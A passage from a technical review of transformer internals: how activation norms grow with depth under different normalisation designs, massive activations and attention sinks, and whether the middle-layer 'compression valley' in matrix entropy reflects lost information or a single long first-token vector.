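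Isotropy seems to help most in tasks that rank items by similarity, where tight clusters cause sudden jumps in the scores. Mickus and colleagues cite gains in document retrieval and in matching sentences across languages. A developer matching sentences across languages wants to avoid a separate cluster for each language, because a French sentence should lie closer to its German translation than to other French sentences. *Shrink the longest* (2025) proposes increasing isotropy with a training penalty based on the same growing-ball construction as Persistence. Whether such a penalty is worth using depends on the task, and a developer who only needs reliable cosines can standardise the hidden states without retraining the model.

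## Activation norm: how the length of hidden states changes with depth

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors it compares. Activation norm is that length, the square root of the sum of a hidden state's squared coordinates:

$$\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

Each token's hidden state has its own norm at every layer. Wider models tend to have larger norms even if their coordinates are the same size. For example, a vector with 1,024 coordinates of size 1 has a norm of 32, and one with 4,096 has a norm of 64. Some papers avoid this dependence on width by reporting the variance of the coordinates, which equals the squared norm divided by the width if the coordinates average zero.

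Most studies plot one number per layer to summarise the norms of many tokens, a few of which can be enormous. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran short sentences through LLaMA2-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. At one layer, the four largest coordinates were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 in magnitude, while the median was 0.2. The first is about 1.7 times the second, and the third is about 1.7 times the fourth, which suggests that the first two belong to the opening token and the other two to a full stop or line break. Those two tokens would then have lengths of about 3,044 and 933, compared with about 20 for an ordinary token.

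In this model, only the opening token and the first full stop or line break have such large coordinates, however long the text is. The summary therefore depends on text length:

| Summary of the norms | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | 414 | 24 |
| Root mean square | 1,007 | 103 |

The ordinary tokens are the same in both columns. A variance averaged over tokens behaves like the last row. Because it averages squares, two exceptional tokens can dominate it even in a long text. The median describes ordinary tokens much better, and the exceptional ones can be reported separately.

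### Why later updates turn the vector less

Suppose the residual stream of a pre-norm model has length $r$, and a block that has read a normalised copy of it adds an output of length $u$ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the new length and the angle through which the vector turns are

$$r' = \sqrt{r^2 + u^2} \qquad \theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{u}{r}\right)$$

An output of length 10 has very different effects depending on the length of the vector it joins:

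| Length before | Length after | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.1 | 45° |
| 50 | 51.0 | 11.3° |
| 100 | 100.5 | 5.7° |
| 500 | 500.1 | 1.1° |

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a whole network. If every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1 to the hidden state, the expected squared length after $L$ layers is $L$, so the length is about $\sqrt{L}$. The second layer turns the hidden state by about 45 degrees but the 101st turns it by only 5.7 degrees, so a later layer must add a larger vector to turn it by the same angle.

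If every layer turned the vector by the same angle $\theta$, layer outputs would have to grow in proportion to the stream. The stream's length would then be multiplied by $1/\cos\theta$ at each layer, so it would grow exponentially. Later layers can therefore have as much influence as earlier ones even when the length grows by a constant factor per layer. Their influence falls when their outputs grow more slowly than the stream.

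Real outputs are rarely exactly perpendicular to the stream. An output that points partly along the existing vector lengthens it more and turns it less than a perpendicular output of the same length would, while one that points partly against it can shorten it.

### Growth rates in trained models

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model. At that rate, a typical hidden state becomes almost five times as long over those 36 layers. They left the start token out of the averages because its norm followed a different curve, growing very fast at first.

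To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer's output must be 30% as long as the stream if it is at right angles to it, but only 4.5% as long if it points in the same direction. Heimersheim and Turner found that the measured outputs were much too short to explain the growth if their directions were unrelated to the stream's. Part of each output must therefore have pointed in the same direction as the stream.

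They suggest that growth helps the model replace old information. To delete a vector from the stream, a block has to write its exact negative, which is difficult because the block receives only a normalised copy of the stream, which does not preserve the vector's original size. Writing new information at a larger scale is easier. Some evidence from the weights supports this account. The weight matrices that determine attention outputs grew at about the same rate as the outputs, and feed-forward blocks in layers 30 to 43 gave steadily larger outputs even for random inputs of fixed size. But those random inputs produced much larger outputs than real hidden states did, so the mechanism is only partly understood.

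The norm also does not always grow with depth, and it fell across some layers of several models from EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. Heimersheim and Turner had not expected this, and suggest that these models may predict the normalisation scale well enough to cancel old information after all.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the residual stream it was added to, using Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. At about the same depth as the drop, most outputs went from pointing partly against the stream, which suggests that they erased information, to pointing partly along it.

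A layer can be important even if its output is small relative to the hidden state. When the researchers skipped layers in the second half of the model, the computations in later layers changed little, but the predicted probabilities changed about as much as when they skipped earlier layers. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction directly and largely independently of one another.

### What normalisation removes

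Leaving aside its learned scale, RMSNorm can be written in terms of the norm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Doubling $h$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the next block receives the same input and gives the same output. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the match is not quite exact.) But that output is now added to a vector twice as long, so it changes the vector's direction less. If the stream has length 40 and the output has length 10 at right angles to it, adding the output turns the stream by 14 degrees. Doubling the stream first reduces the turn to 7 degrees. The scale of a hidden state therefore affects how much later updates change its direction, even though normalization removes that scale from each block's input.

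Raw norms therefore cannot be compared across models. In a pre-norm model with separate input and output embeddings, multiplying the input embeddings and every block's output weights by ten makes every hidden state ten times as long. The relative size of each update stays the same, and the final normalisation removes the factor of ten, so the rescaled model makes the same predictions as the original.

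Released models differ greatly in the scale of their activations. The largest coordinate in LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, while some activations in Gemma 3 exceed about 65,500, the largest number float16 can represent, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025).

Within one model, a change in a hidden state's norm has to be compared with the usual norm at each layer. At GPT2-XL's growth rate, the norm for an ordinary token increases by about 55% over ten layers, so a token whose norm stayed the same between layers 20 and 30 would be unusual. Dividing each norm by the median at the same layer removes this trend. Researchers need to make the same comparison before treating a large norm as a sign of reasoning.

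### Where the normalisation is placed

How much the norm grows with depth depends heavily on where a model normalises. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared three designs in models with 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters. In the table, $F$ is an attention or feed-forward block.

| Design | New hidden state | Variance with depth after training |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $\text{Norm}(h + F(h))$ | Roughly constant |
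| Pre-norm | $h + F(\text{Norm}(h))$ | Exponential growth |
| Peri-norm | $h + \text{Norm}(F(\text{Norm}(h)))$ | Roughly linear growth |

Before training, the variance in pre-norm models also grew about linearly. The exponential growth appeared as training enlarged the block outputs. Peri-norm limits this growth by normalising each output before adding it to the hidden state, as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 do. The peri-norm models also performed better. At 1.5 billion parameters, their average benchmark score was 56.6, compared with 53.7 for pre-norm. However, we cannot tell from average variance alone whether the hidden states of all tokens grow or a few become enormous. Kim and colleagues connect the pre-norm growth with such enormous states.

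*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that under peri-norm the size of the coordinates grows at most linearly with depth and their variance at most quadratically, while neither has a bound under pre-norm. Kim and colleagues measured linear growth in variance, which is consistent with the quadratic bound. When outputs have a fixed length, the variance grows linearly if their directions are unrelated and quadratically if they all point the same way.

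These limits don't keep the values small, because the output normalisation has its own learned scale. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* links the overflow in Gemma 3 to an output normalisation that produced excessively large values.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that growing norms make the deep layers of pre-norm models ineffective. The longer a hidden state is, the less a given change to it affects the normalised copy that the block reads. In deep layers, the block's output therefore hardly responds to changes in the hidden state, and the layer as a whole behaves almost like the identity map.

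Their mathematical argument is weaker than it appears. They prove that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially, then use the exponential case to argue that very deep layers do almost nothing. But the formula in their lemma multiplies the variance $\sigma^2$ by about $1 + 1/\sigma$ at each layer, which adds about $\sigma$. The standard deviation then rises by about one half per layer, so the variance grows with the square of the depth. Deeper layers are still closer to the identity, but they approach it too slowly for the combined effect of many deep layers to vanish.

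Experiments provide stronger evidence. Sun, Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from several pre-norm models and found that removing a deep layer usually had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, the deep layers mattered most on a reading test. The same contrast appeared between two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in their normalisation. The pre-norm results are compatible with the finding that late layers change the predicted probabilities, because a multiple-choice score changes only when the top answer does.

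They also report that hidden states in neighbouring deep layers are very similar, often with an angular distance below 0.2. Their scale runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions, so 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees. To turn a hidden state by 36 degrees, an output at right angles to it must be 73% as long as the hidden state. Only distances much closer to zero, like those in the last third of LLaMA2-13B, show that layers barely turn the hidden state.

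Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides each normalised input by the square root of the layer number. It slowed the growth in variance and improved models with up to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not increase the use of later layers and instead concentrated computation in earlier ones. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models with up to 512 layers and found that LayerNorm Scaling and peri-norm both got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256. *LayerRoPE* proposes a competing design, but it tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Slower norm growth alone evidently does not make deep layers useful.

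### Massive activations

Gradual growth across ordinary tokens is different from the sudden appearance of a few enormous coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues call a coordinate a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer's hidden states. The largest they found in Mixtral-8x7B was 7,100, compared with a median of 0.3.

Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B. In some models, such as LLaMA2-13B, the first token always has them and no other token does. In other models, they also occur on punctuation or on words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

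Unusually large norms can occur away from the first position. In Mistral-7B, *House of Cards* (2024) found them on the first full stop when the text had no start token. Adding a start token moved them from the full stop to that token. Searching for large norms is therefore safer than deleting the first row of every hidden-state matrix.

Their values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 in LLaMA2-7B, with a standard deviation of 141, and 1,278 in LLaMA2-13B, with a standard deviation of 15. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the models use these values by changing them at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, setting them to zero lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their averages left it at 69%. The model therefore needs these values but not their variation between texts, so they act much like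 the constant term in a linear equation.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations appear and disappear. One or two early blocks, usually feed-forward blocks, write these very large values into the residual stream. The stream carries them through the middle of the network almost unchanged, because the blocks there write values hundreds of times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. The norm of a token with massive activations therefore jumps, stays level and then drops, whereas the norm of an ordinary token in GPT2-XL rises gradually.

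The first token reliably develops massive activations because its attention output depends on no other token and is a fixed linear function of its own vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item in first position in seven models, and in each model at least 98% of the items developed massive activations.

The feed-forward block then amplifies the signal. In recent models, this block multiplies two transformed copies of its input, so doubling a large input can quadruple the output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the amplification by assuming that the block's nonlinear function leaves its input almost unchanged for these tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that this assumption was approximately true in only one of six models.

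Mao and colleagues found a simpler trigger, a single coordinate of the block's normalised input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 for the first token in one example, while all other coordinates were below 2 in magnitude. To test whether this coordinate was the cause, they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest value in each to a chosen position. Massive activations appeared when that value was at position 894, but not when it was at position 0 or 1742. The activations grew with the value at 894, up to about 400.

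### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations often become attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives most of the attention from many heads even though its content doesn't justify it. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so some tokens receive weight even when none are relevant.

Normalisation connects the two phenomena. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the first token has a length of about 3,044. Leaving aside its learned scale, RMSNorm would reduce the token's two largest coordinates to about 55 and 33, and a coordinate of 0.2 to 0.004, so almost nothing specific to the token would remain. Since the massive activations keep nearly the same ratio wherever they occur, the next attention block receives nearly identical inputs from all tokens that have them. The key vectors of these tokens are therefore nearly constant, and a head can learn queries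 that match them when a default target is useful.

Measuring massive activations requires the largest coordinate or the norm of the first token at each layer, while measuring attention sinks requires the attention weights. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, count the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. When they removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start token in LLaMA3 8B, that token's norm stayed within twice that of other tokens, and the share of sink heads fell from at least 85% to zero. The removal also prevented most of the usual fall in matrix entropy.

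But a model trained without large massive activations can still develop sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different settings (lower perplexity means better prediction):

| Training setup | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm, 100 billion tokens | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of block outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
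| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Standard pre-norm, 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The extra normalisation cut the largest activation by 86% but hardly changed the sinks. The two results are compatible, because removing massive activations from a finished model breaks a mechanism it relies on, while a model trained without them can learn a different one. The table also shows that the size of massive activations is a poor guide to quality, since changing one training setting can more than triple it.

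Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, measured attention sinks and massive activations separately in four small models. They measured sinks as the average attention from later tokens to the first, and massive activations as the largest coordinate at each layer, averaged over layers. Adding a gate that can shrink each attention output lowered the average largest coordinate from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to the first token fell only from 32% to 26%, which is well within the variation between training runs, since it ranged from 9% to 46% without the gate. In another pair of models, replacing the running sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs cut the largest coordinate by 60% but left the sink about as strong.

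These models had only about a million parameters, and their average largest coordinates were below the threshold of 100 for massive activations. Rizwan and colleagues quote results that show the same separation at a more realistic scale, in a model with 15 billion parameters. A gate on the attention outputs reduced the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94 and attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate on the value vectors alone reduced the largest activation almost as much, to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention.

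## Why middle layers look compressed

In decoder-only models, the matrix entropy of a text's tokens usually starts high, falls sharply within the first few layers, stays low through the middle of the network and rises again near the end. Researchers call this dip the compression valley. The norm of the first token follows roughly the opposite pattern, jumping where the entropy falls and returning towards the norms of the other tokens where the entropy recovers.

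Middle layers may look compressed because the model discards detail there, or because a single very long vector dominates the measurement while the other tokens' vectors stay about as varied as before.

### Middle layers outperform the last one

The first explanation comes from experiments by Skean and colleagues, who used each layer's hidden states as text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts). They tested these embeddings on 32 English tasks: ten on classification, nine on sentence similarity, six on clustering, four on reranking and three on recognising matching pairs. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention.

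In nearly every task, some layer did better than the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%. An earlier paper from the same group, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, gives average scores for three models (LLM2Vec is a version of Llama 3 adapted for embeddings):

| Model | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
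| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% |

These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer using its scores on the same tasks. A developer who has to choose a layer in advance should expect smaller gains.

Skean and colleagues also computed seven measures at every layer. Prompt entropy, dataset entropy, effective rank and LiDAR are familiar. Of the other three, curvature is the average angle between successive steps from one token's hidden state to the next. InfoNCE and DiME, like LiDAR, measure whether altered versions of a text stay closer to each other than to other texts.

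Pythia's entropy dipped markedly in the middle layers, and the dip was deeper in larger models. BERT's entropy stayed high, and Mamba's was fairly flat. Among image transformers, AIM, which predicts patches in order, also had a dip and performed best in its middle layers. The four that don't predict patches in order performed steadily better up to the last layer. Skean and colleagues concluded that next-item prediction creates an information bottleneck, in which the model keeps what helps its predictions and filters out the rest.

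Mamba weakens this argument, because its middle layers also outperform its last layer even though it has no comparable valley. A simpler explanation, which Skean and colleagues also mention, is that the last layer does worse because it specialises in predicting the next token.

They describe all the measures as strongly related to task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M, with DiME, curvature and InfoNCE among the strongest. LiDAR and dataset entropy were the strongest in BERT. The rank correlations for Pythia were negative for every measure except InfoNCE. High LiDAR and DiME values are supposed to indicate good representations, yet layers with higher values scored lower on the tasks. Pythia 410M has only 24 layers, and the measures change smoothly from one to the next. Any measure that dips or peaks in the middle will therefore correlate with a score that peaks there.

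The earlier paper reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy in the intermediate layers of Llama 3 8B and performance on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. It found no such relationship in Mamba2 8B, but that model scored 26.8%, and guessing would give 25%, so it had almost no above-chance performance that could correlate with entropy.

### How one token can produce the valley

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single long vector forces matrix entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely the others line up with the first, from 0 if they are all at right angles to it to 1 if they all lie along the same line. The largest singular value then satisfies

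$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The proof uses the fact that the square of the largest singular value is the largest sum of the rows' squared projections onto any one direction. Along the first token's direction, that token contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$, so the square of the largest singular value is at least $M + \alpha R$.

Dividing by $M + R$, the total squared length of all the rows, gives a minimum share for the leading direction. Writing $c = M/R$, this minimum is

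$$p = \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

and the matrix entropy of a matrix of rank $r$ is at most

$$H \le -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

The first two terms are the entropy of dividing the total between the leading direction and everything else, which is never more than $\log 2$. The last term is the most that the other directions can add, which they do when they share the remaining $1-p$ equally. When $p$ is close to 1, they have so little to share that the entropy must be low, however many of them there are. (The bound requires $p$ to be at least $1/r$, which a dominant first token ensures.)

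Suppose a text has 500 tokens. The first token's hidden state has length 100, and the other 499 hidden states have length 1 and are at right angles to the first and to one another. Then $M$ is 10,000, $R$ is 499 and $\alpha$ is 0, so $p$ is 0.952. The three terms are 0.046, 0.145 and 0.295, which add up to 0.486, so the effective rank is $e^{0.486}$, or 1.63. Without the first token, the effective rank would be 499.

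The bound falls slowly at first and then steeply as the first token gets longer:

| Length of the first token | Highest possible effective rank |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 10 | 278 |
| 30 | 18 |
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 |

In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, the norm of the first token's hidden state was about 150 times that of an ordinary token's. Any alignment between the first token's hidden state and the others would lower the bound further.

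Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether real valleys arise this way in six models, using about 7,500 mathematics word problems. They correlated the layer-by-layer changes in the first token's norm with those in matrix entropy and found an average correlation of −0.9. Correlating changes is better than correlating raw values, which could correlate merely because both drift with depth, but a few abrupt jumps can dominate the result. Llama 3 8B was an outlier because its first token had a very large norm in almost every layer, which left few changes to compare.

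In each model, the jump occurred at the same layer regardless of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the massive activations on the first token mainly to the feed-forward block of one layer, which would explain why the valley starts so suddenly. In Pythia 410M, the theoretical bound was very close to the measured entropy in the middle layers but much higher in the early layers, before the norm of the first token's hidden state became large.

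The ablation in Llama 3 8B, which kept the start token's norm close to other tokens' norms, is stronger evidence than the correlation. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues label these values both as normalised and as bits. If they are normalised by the maximum entropy, 0.5 means an effective rank of about 14 for a 200-token text, and 0.02 means 1.1. If they are bits, the effective ranks are only 1.4 and 1.01, and the ablated model would still be heavily compressed. The first reading fits the labels on the curves better.

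Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B need more than one removal because they build up their massive activations in stages. Removing only one stage restored only part of the entropy. Gemma 7B reaches a similar imbalance differently, in that all its tokens start with large norms and the ordinary ones then shrink until the first token dominates. A plot of the first token's norm alone would not show this, so the ratio to the other tokens' norms is more useful.

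The theory may also help explain a result in the earlier paper by Skean and colleagues. In the middle layers of transformers, prompts from a medical chatbot dataset fell into two groups, one with much higher entropy than the other. Prompt length, semantic complexity and overlap with the training data did not explain the split. An easy next test would be to compare the largest token norms in the two groups.

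### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build on these results to divide a model's depth into three stages. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, attention spreads over many tokens, which lets each token gather context. Between about 20% and 85% of the depth, the first token's hidden state has a very large norm, and many heads attend mainly to that token. Its value vectors in these heads are close to zero, so the heads add almost nothing to the other tokens.

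In the last 15% of layers, the hidden states of ordinary tokens grow until the first token's norm is less than ten times theirs, down from more than a thousand times. Most attention heads then attend to specific positions, such as the current token or the one before it. Bloom 1.7B instead goes back to spreading its attention widely. It is the only model in the comparison without rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the query and key vectors.

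Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the best depth depended on the task. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states performed best between 25% and 75% of the model's depth. Next-token predictions, made by applying the model's output layer to intermediate states, kept improving up to the last layer. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed flat until about halfway through the model and then rose. They infer that compression helps with embedding tasks, while generation also needs the refinement in later layers.

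The stages describe attention and norms well, but the inference that compression explains the middle layers' better results on embedding tasks is based on the two occurring at the same depth. Removing the massive activations and repeating the embedding tasks would test this directly. If the middle layers still did best, this kind of compression could not be the reason.

### Low entropy without lost information

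The 500-token example is a serious problem for the information-bottleneck interpretation. Its matrix has an effective rank of 1.63, yet all 499 ordinary tokens remain distinct. Matrix entropy measures how evenly squared length is spread over directions, and a model can change that without discarding any information about the text.

The middle layers must also preserve any detail of the wording that affects the final prediction, because each layer computes its output from the hidden states of the layer before. A model that correctly repeats an unusual name from the start of a text cannot have lost that name in its middle layers. These layers may still discard details that the model never uses, but low entropy is poor evidence that they do.

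Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the few dominant directions preserve high-level context. This is hard to reconcile with their results, because the main direction belongs to a token whose state is almost the same in every text.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well a model's activations predict its uncertainty about the next token. The full activations gave an $R^2$ between about 0.6 and 0.8, while neither the leading direction nor the norm gave one above 0.07. Removing the leading direction changed the $R^2$ of the full activations by at most about 0.05 in seven of eight models, but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.62 in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the information useful for this prediction was therefore outside the direction that dominates the spectrum.

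The blocks of a pre-norm model also read only a normalised copy of the residual stream. In the 500-token example, giving every token's vector the same length raises the effective rank from 1.63 to 500, so the next block receives a fully spread-out matrix even though the raw one looks almost one-dimensional.

Measurements by Skean and colleagues fit this account. They measured entropy at several points within each layer and found only mild compression in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Entropy dropped markedly after the model added those outputs to the residual stream. They suggested that residual connections filter out noise. A simpler reading is that the residual stream carries the first token's large-norm vector through the middle layers, while the individual blocks' outputs do not contain it.

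### What remains without the first token

The cleanest test would be to leave the model intact, drop the first token and any other tokens with unusually large norms from each prompt-level matrix, and recompute the entropy at every layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report this test. Their ablation changes the model's later computations as well as the matrix, so it cannot show how compressed the ordinary tokens are in the original model.

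Centring, which subtracts the average token, does not remove the effect of a long first token. In the 500-token example, it shortens the first token by only 0.2% and leaves the effective rank at 1.63. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, centred each prompt-level matrix in 14 decoder-only models and computed the eigenvalue version of effective rank. On 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose in every model. A long first token would produce the same minimum despite the centring.

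Eliasof distinguishes this minimum from an information-bottleneck training objective. The study also measured how parts of a prompt vary together, and found that in late layers the pattern followed the structure of the question. Yes-or-no questions, for instance, showed strong coupling between the context and the answer options. The models' preference for the right answer also emerged well after the minimum. These findings are more informative about how a model compares answers than the minimum is.

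Wang's measurements on Qwen3-0.6B come closer to a direct test, although they pool tokens from many texts. After all token vectors were scaled to the same length, the middle layer spanned more directions than the last layer by the eigenvalue version of effective rank, but slightly fewer by RankMe. Any compression that remains among this model's ordinary tokens is therefore small, and which of the two layers looks more compressed depends on the measure.

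A dataset-level matrix includes the first token's state if it is built from token averages, but not if it is built from last-token states. In the 500-token example, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.2 to the average, and the other 499 together contribute one of length 0.045. The averages of two texts that share only the first token's state would therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.95.

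Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that the intrinsic dimension of last-token states rises in the middle layers. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally, even if the points lie on a curved surface. Their estimator compares the distance from a point to its $k$th nearest neighbour with the distance to its $2k$th. The number of neighbours within a given distance grows as that distance raised to the power of the dimension, so doubling the number of neighbours means going twice as far on a line but only 7% further in ten dimensions.

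One study measured the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in five models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a general training corpus, in sets of 10,000. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below the 4,096 coordinates available. In most models, it began to rise around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high.

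Cheng et al. and Queipo-de-Llano et al. both tested Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B. In the layers where entropy within a text is very low, intrinsic dimension across texts is highest, so the models evidently do not squeeze different texts together there.

Several results tie the peak to language processing. It was absent in untrained models, and when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the corpora, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Texts that were nearest neighbours at the peak tended to be far apart in the first layer, so the model had regrouped them by something other than their initial vectors. Classifiers for syntax and meaning also began to work reasonably well at about this depth. Disorder had the opposite effect within a text, because a within-text measure increases with any variety among tokens, meaningful or not. Skean and colleagues found that replacing words with random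 ones raised the entropy, mostly in early layers.

Valeriani and colleagues had already reported an early peak in intrinsic dimension followed by a valley, mainly in transformers for images and proteins. According to Cheng and colleagues, Valeriani's group placed the processing of meaning in the valley, based on a preliminary test on one language model. Cheng and colleagues place it at the peak, based on five models and three text collections.

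Intrinsic dimension and effective rank measure different things. Points along a curve that winds through 100 dimensions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have an effective rank near 100. Cheng and colleagues changed both the matrix and the measure, so their results do not show how the effective rank of last-token states changes with depth. Computing both quantities on the same last-token matrices would settle this.

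### Why attention makes tokens alike

Transformers can also lose rank because all the token vectors converge on the same vector. For each token, attention computes a weighted average across tokens, and repeated averaging removes differences. Suppose two tokens each give 75% of their attention to themselves and 25% to the other. If the model replaced each token's vector with this average, the difference between the two would halve at every layer, leaving about 0.1% of it after ten layers.

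A skip connection adds the average to the existing vector instead. At each layer, the part that the two tokens share doubles, while their difference grows by half. The difference therefore shrinks by 25% per layer relative to the shared part, leaving about 6% after ten layers. If the model multiplies the attention output by 0.1 before adding it, 63% remains after ten layers. Skip connections therefore slow this convergence, especially when the blocks' outputs are small compared with the stream.

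Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that attention without skip connections or feed-forward blocks collapses extremely fast. According to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), their bound on the distance between the tokens and their average includes a factor raised to the power $3^l$ after $l$ layers. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. The bound guarantees collapse only when the factor is below 1, which depends on the size of the attention weights.

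Dong and colleagues explained the effect of skip connections by expanding the network into paths. As *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) summarises their argument, a path that takes a skip connection omits one attention matrix, so fewer averaging steps are multiplied together. Wu and colleagues later proved that restricting which tokens can attend to each other slows collapse, and that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from 1 to the maximum. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites work that gives conditions under which skip connections fail to prevent collapse unless the weights are also large.

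*Force without transmission* (2026) deliberately produced the collapse by weakening the skip connections of small transformers until the token representations converged on a single direction. It then continued training copies of the collapsed networks, some with an extra loss term that rewarded higher rank and some with the skip connections restored. None of the loss terms on the representations reversed the collapse.

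This is a different condition from the compression valley, even though both give an effective rank close to 1. Rescaling every token to the same length distinguishes them, because it restores the effective rank if one token is very long, as in Qwen3-0.6B, but leaves it close to 1 if all the tokens already point the same way. The residual stream counteracts this condition by keeping ordinary tokens distinct, but it contributes to the compression valley by carrying the long vector that makes the entropy low.

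*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) examined how much rank remains with depth in untrained networks of feed-forward blocks. Its main quantity was the effective rank of the Jacobian, computed from the Jacobian's singular values. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. Its effective rank collapsed with depth in networks without skip connections. In networks with them, the result depended on how strongly each block acts relative to the skip connection that bypasses it.

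In pre-norm networks, this ratio falls as the stream grows, so the rank levels off, whereas in post-norm networks it stays constant and the rank keeps falling. When Everett trained both kinds on a simple image task, networks whose rank had fallen to 1–2% of the width did little better than chance. The deep blocks of a pre-norm network lose little rank because they change the stream so little, which is itself a drawback.

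Everett also found that untrained networks can develop a dominant direction without massive activations. The activation function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so its average output is positive. If a block writes these outputs directly into the stream, every layer adds a similar positive offset, and the offsets accumulate. In a 512-layer network, one direction held nearly all of the total squared length. Transformers pass the outputs through a second weight matrix, which sends each layer's offset in a different direction. Adding this matrix reduced the share to 70%. Centring would remove this dominant direction because all inputs share the offset, but it would not remove one caused by a long first token.

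### Inside the feed-forward blocks

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) measured the wider vectors inside the feed-forward blocks, just before and just after the activation function. They pooled the tokens of each batch, centred them and computed the spectral entropy and participation ratio of their covariance matrix. A pre-norm model normalises the input to these blocks, so a first token with a large norm can't dominate as it does in the raw residual stream.

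Jha and Reagen trained their own GPT-2 models and found that both measures were higher after the activation function than before it. An activation function can raise them by spreading points over more directions. For example, the points (2, −2), (−2, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) all lie on one line, but ReLU turns them into (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which spread over two directions. Jha and Reagen say that the function "reinjects" variance into unused directions. This adds no information, because the function's output depends entirely on its input.

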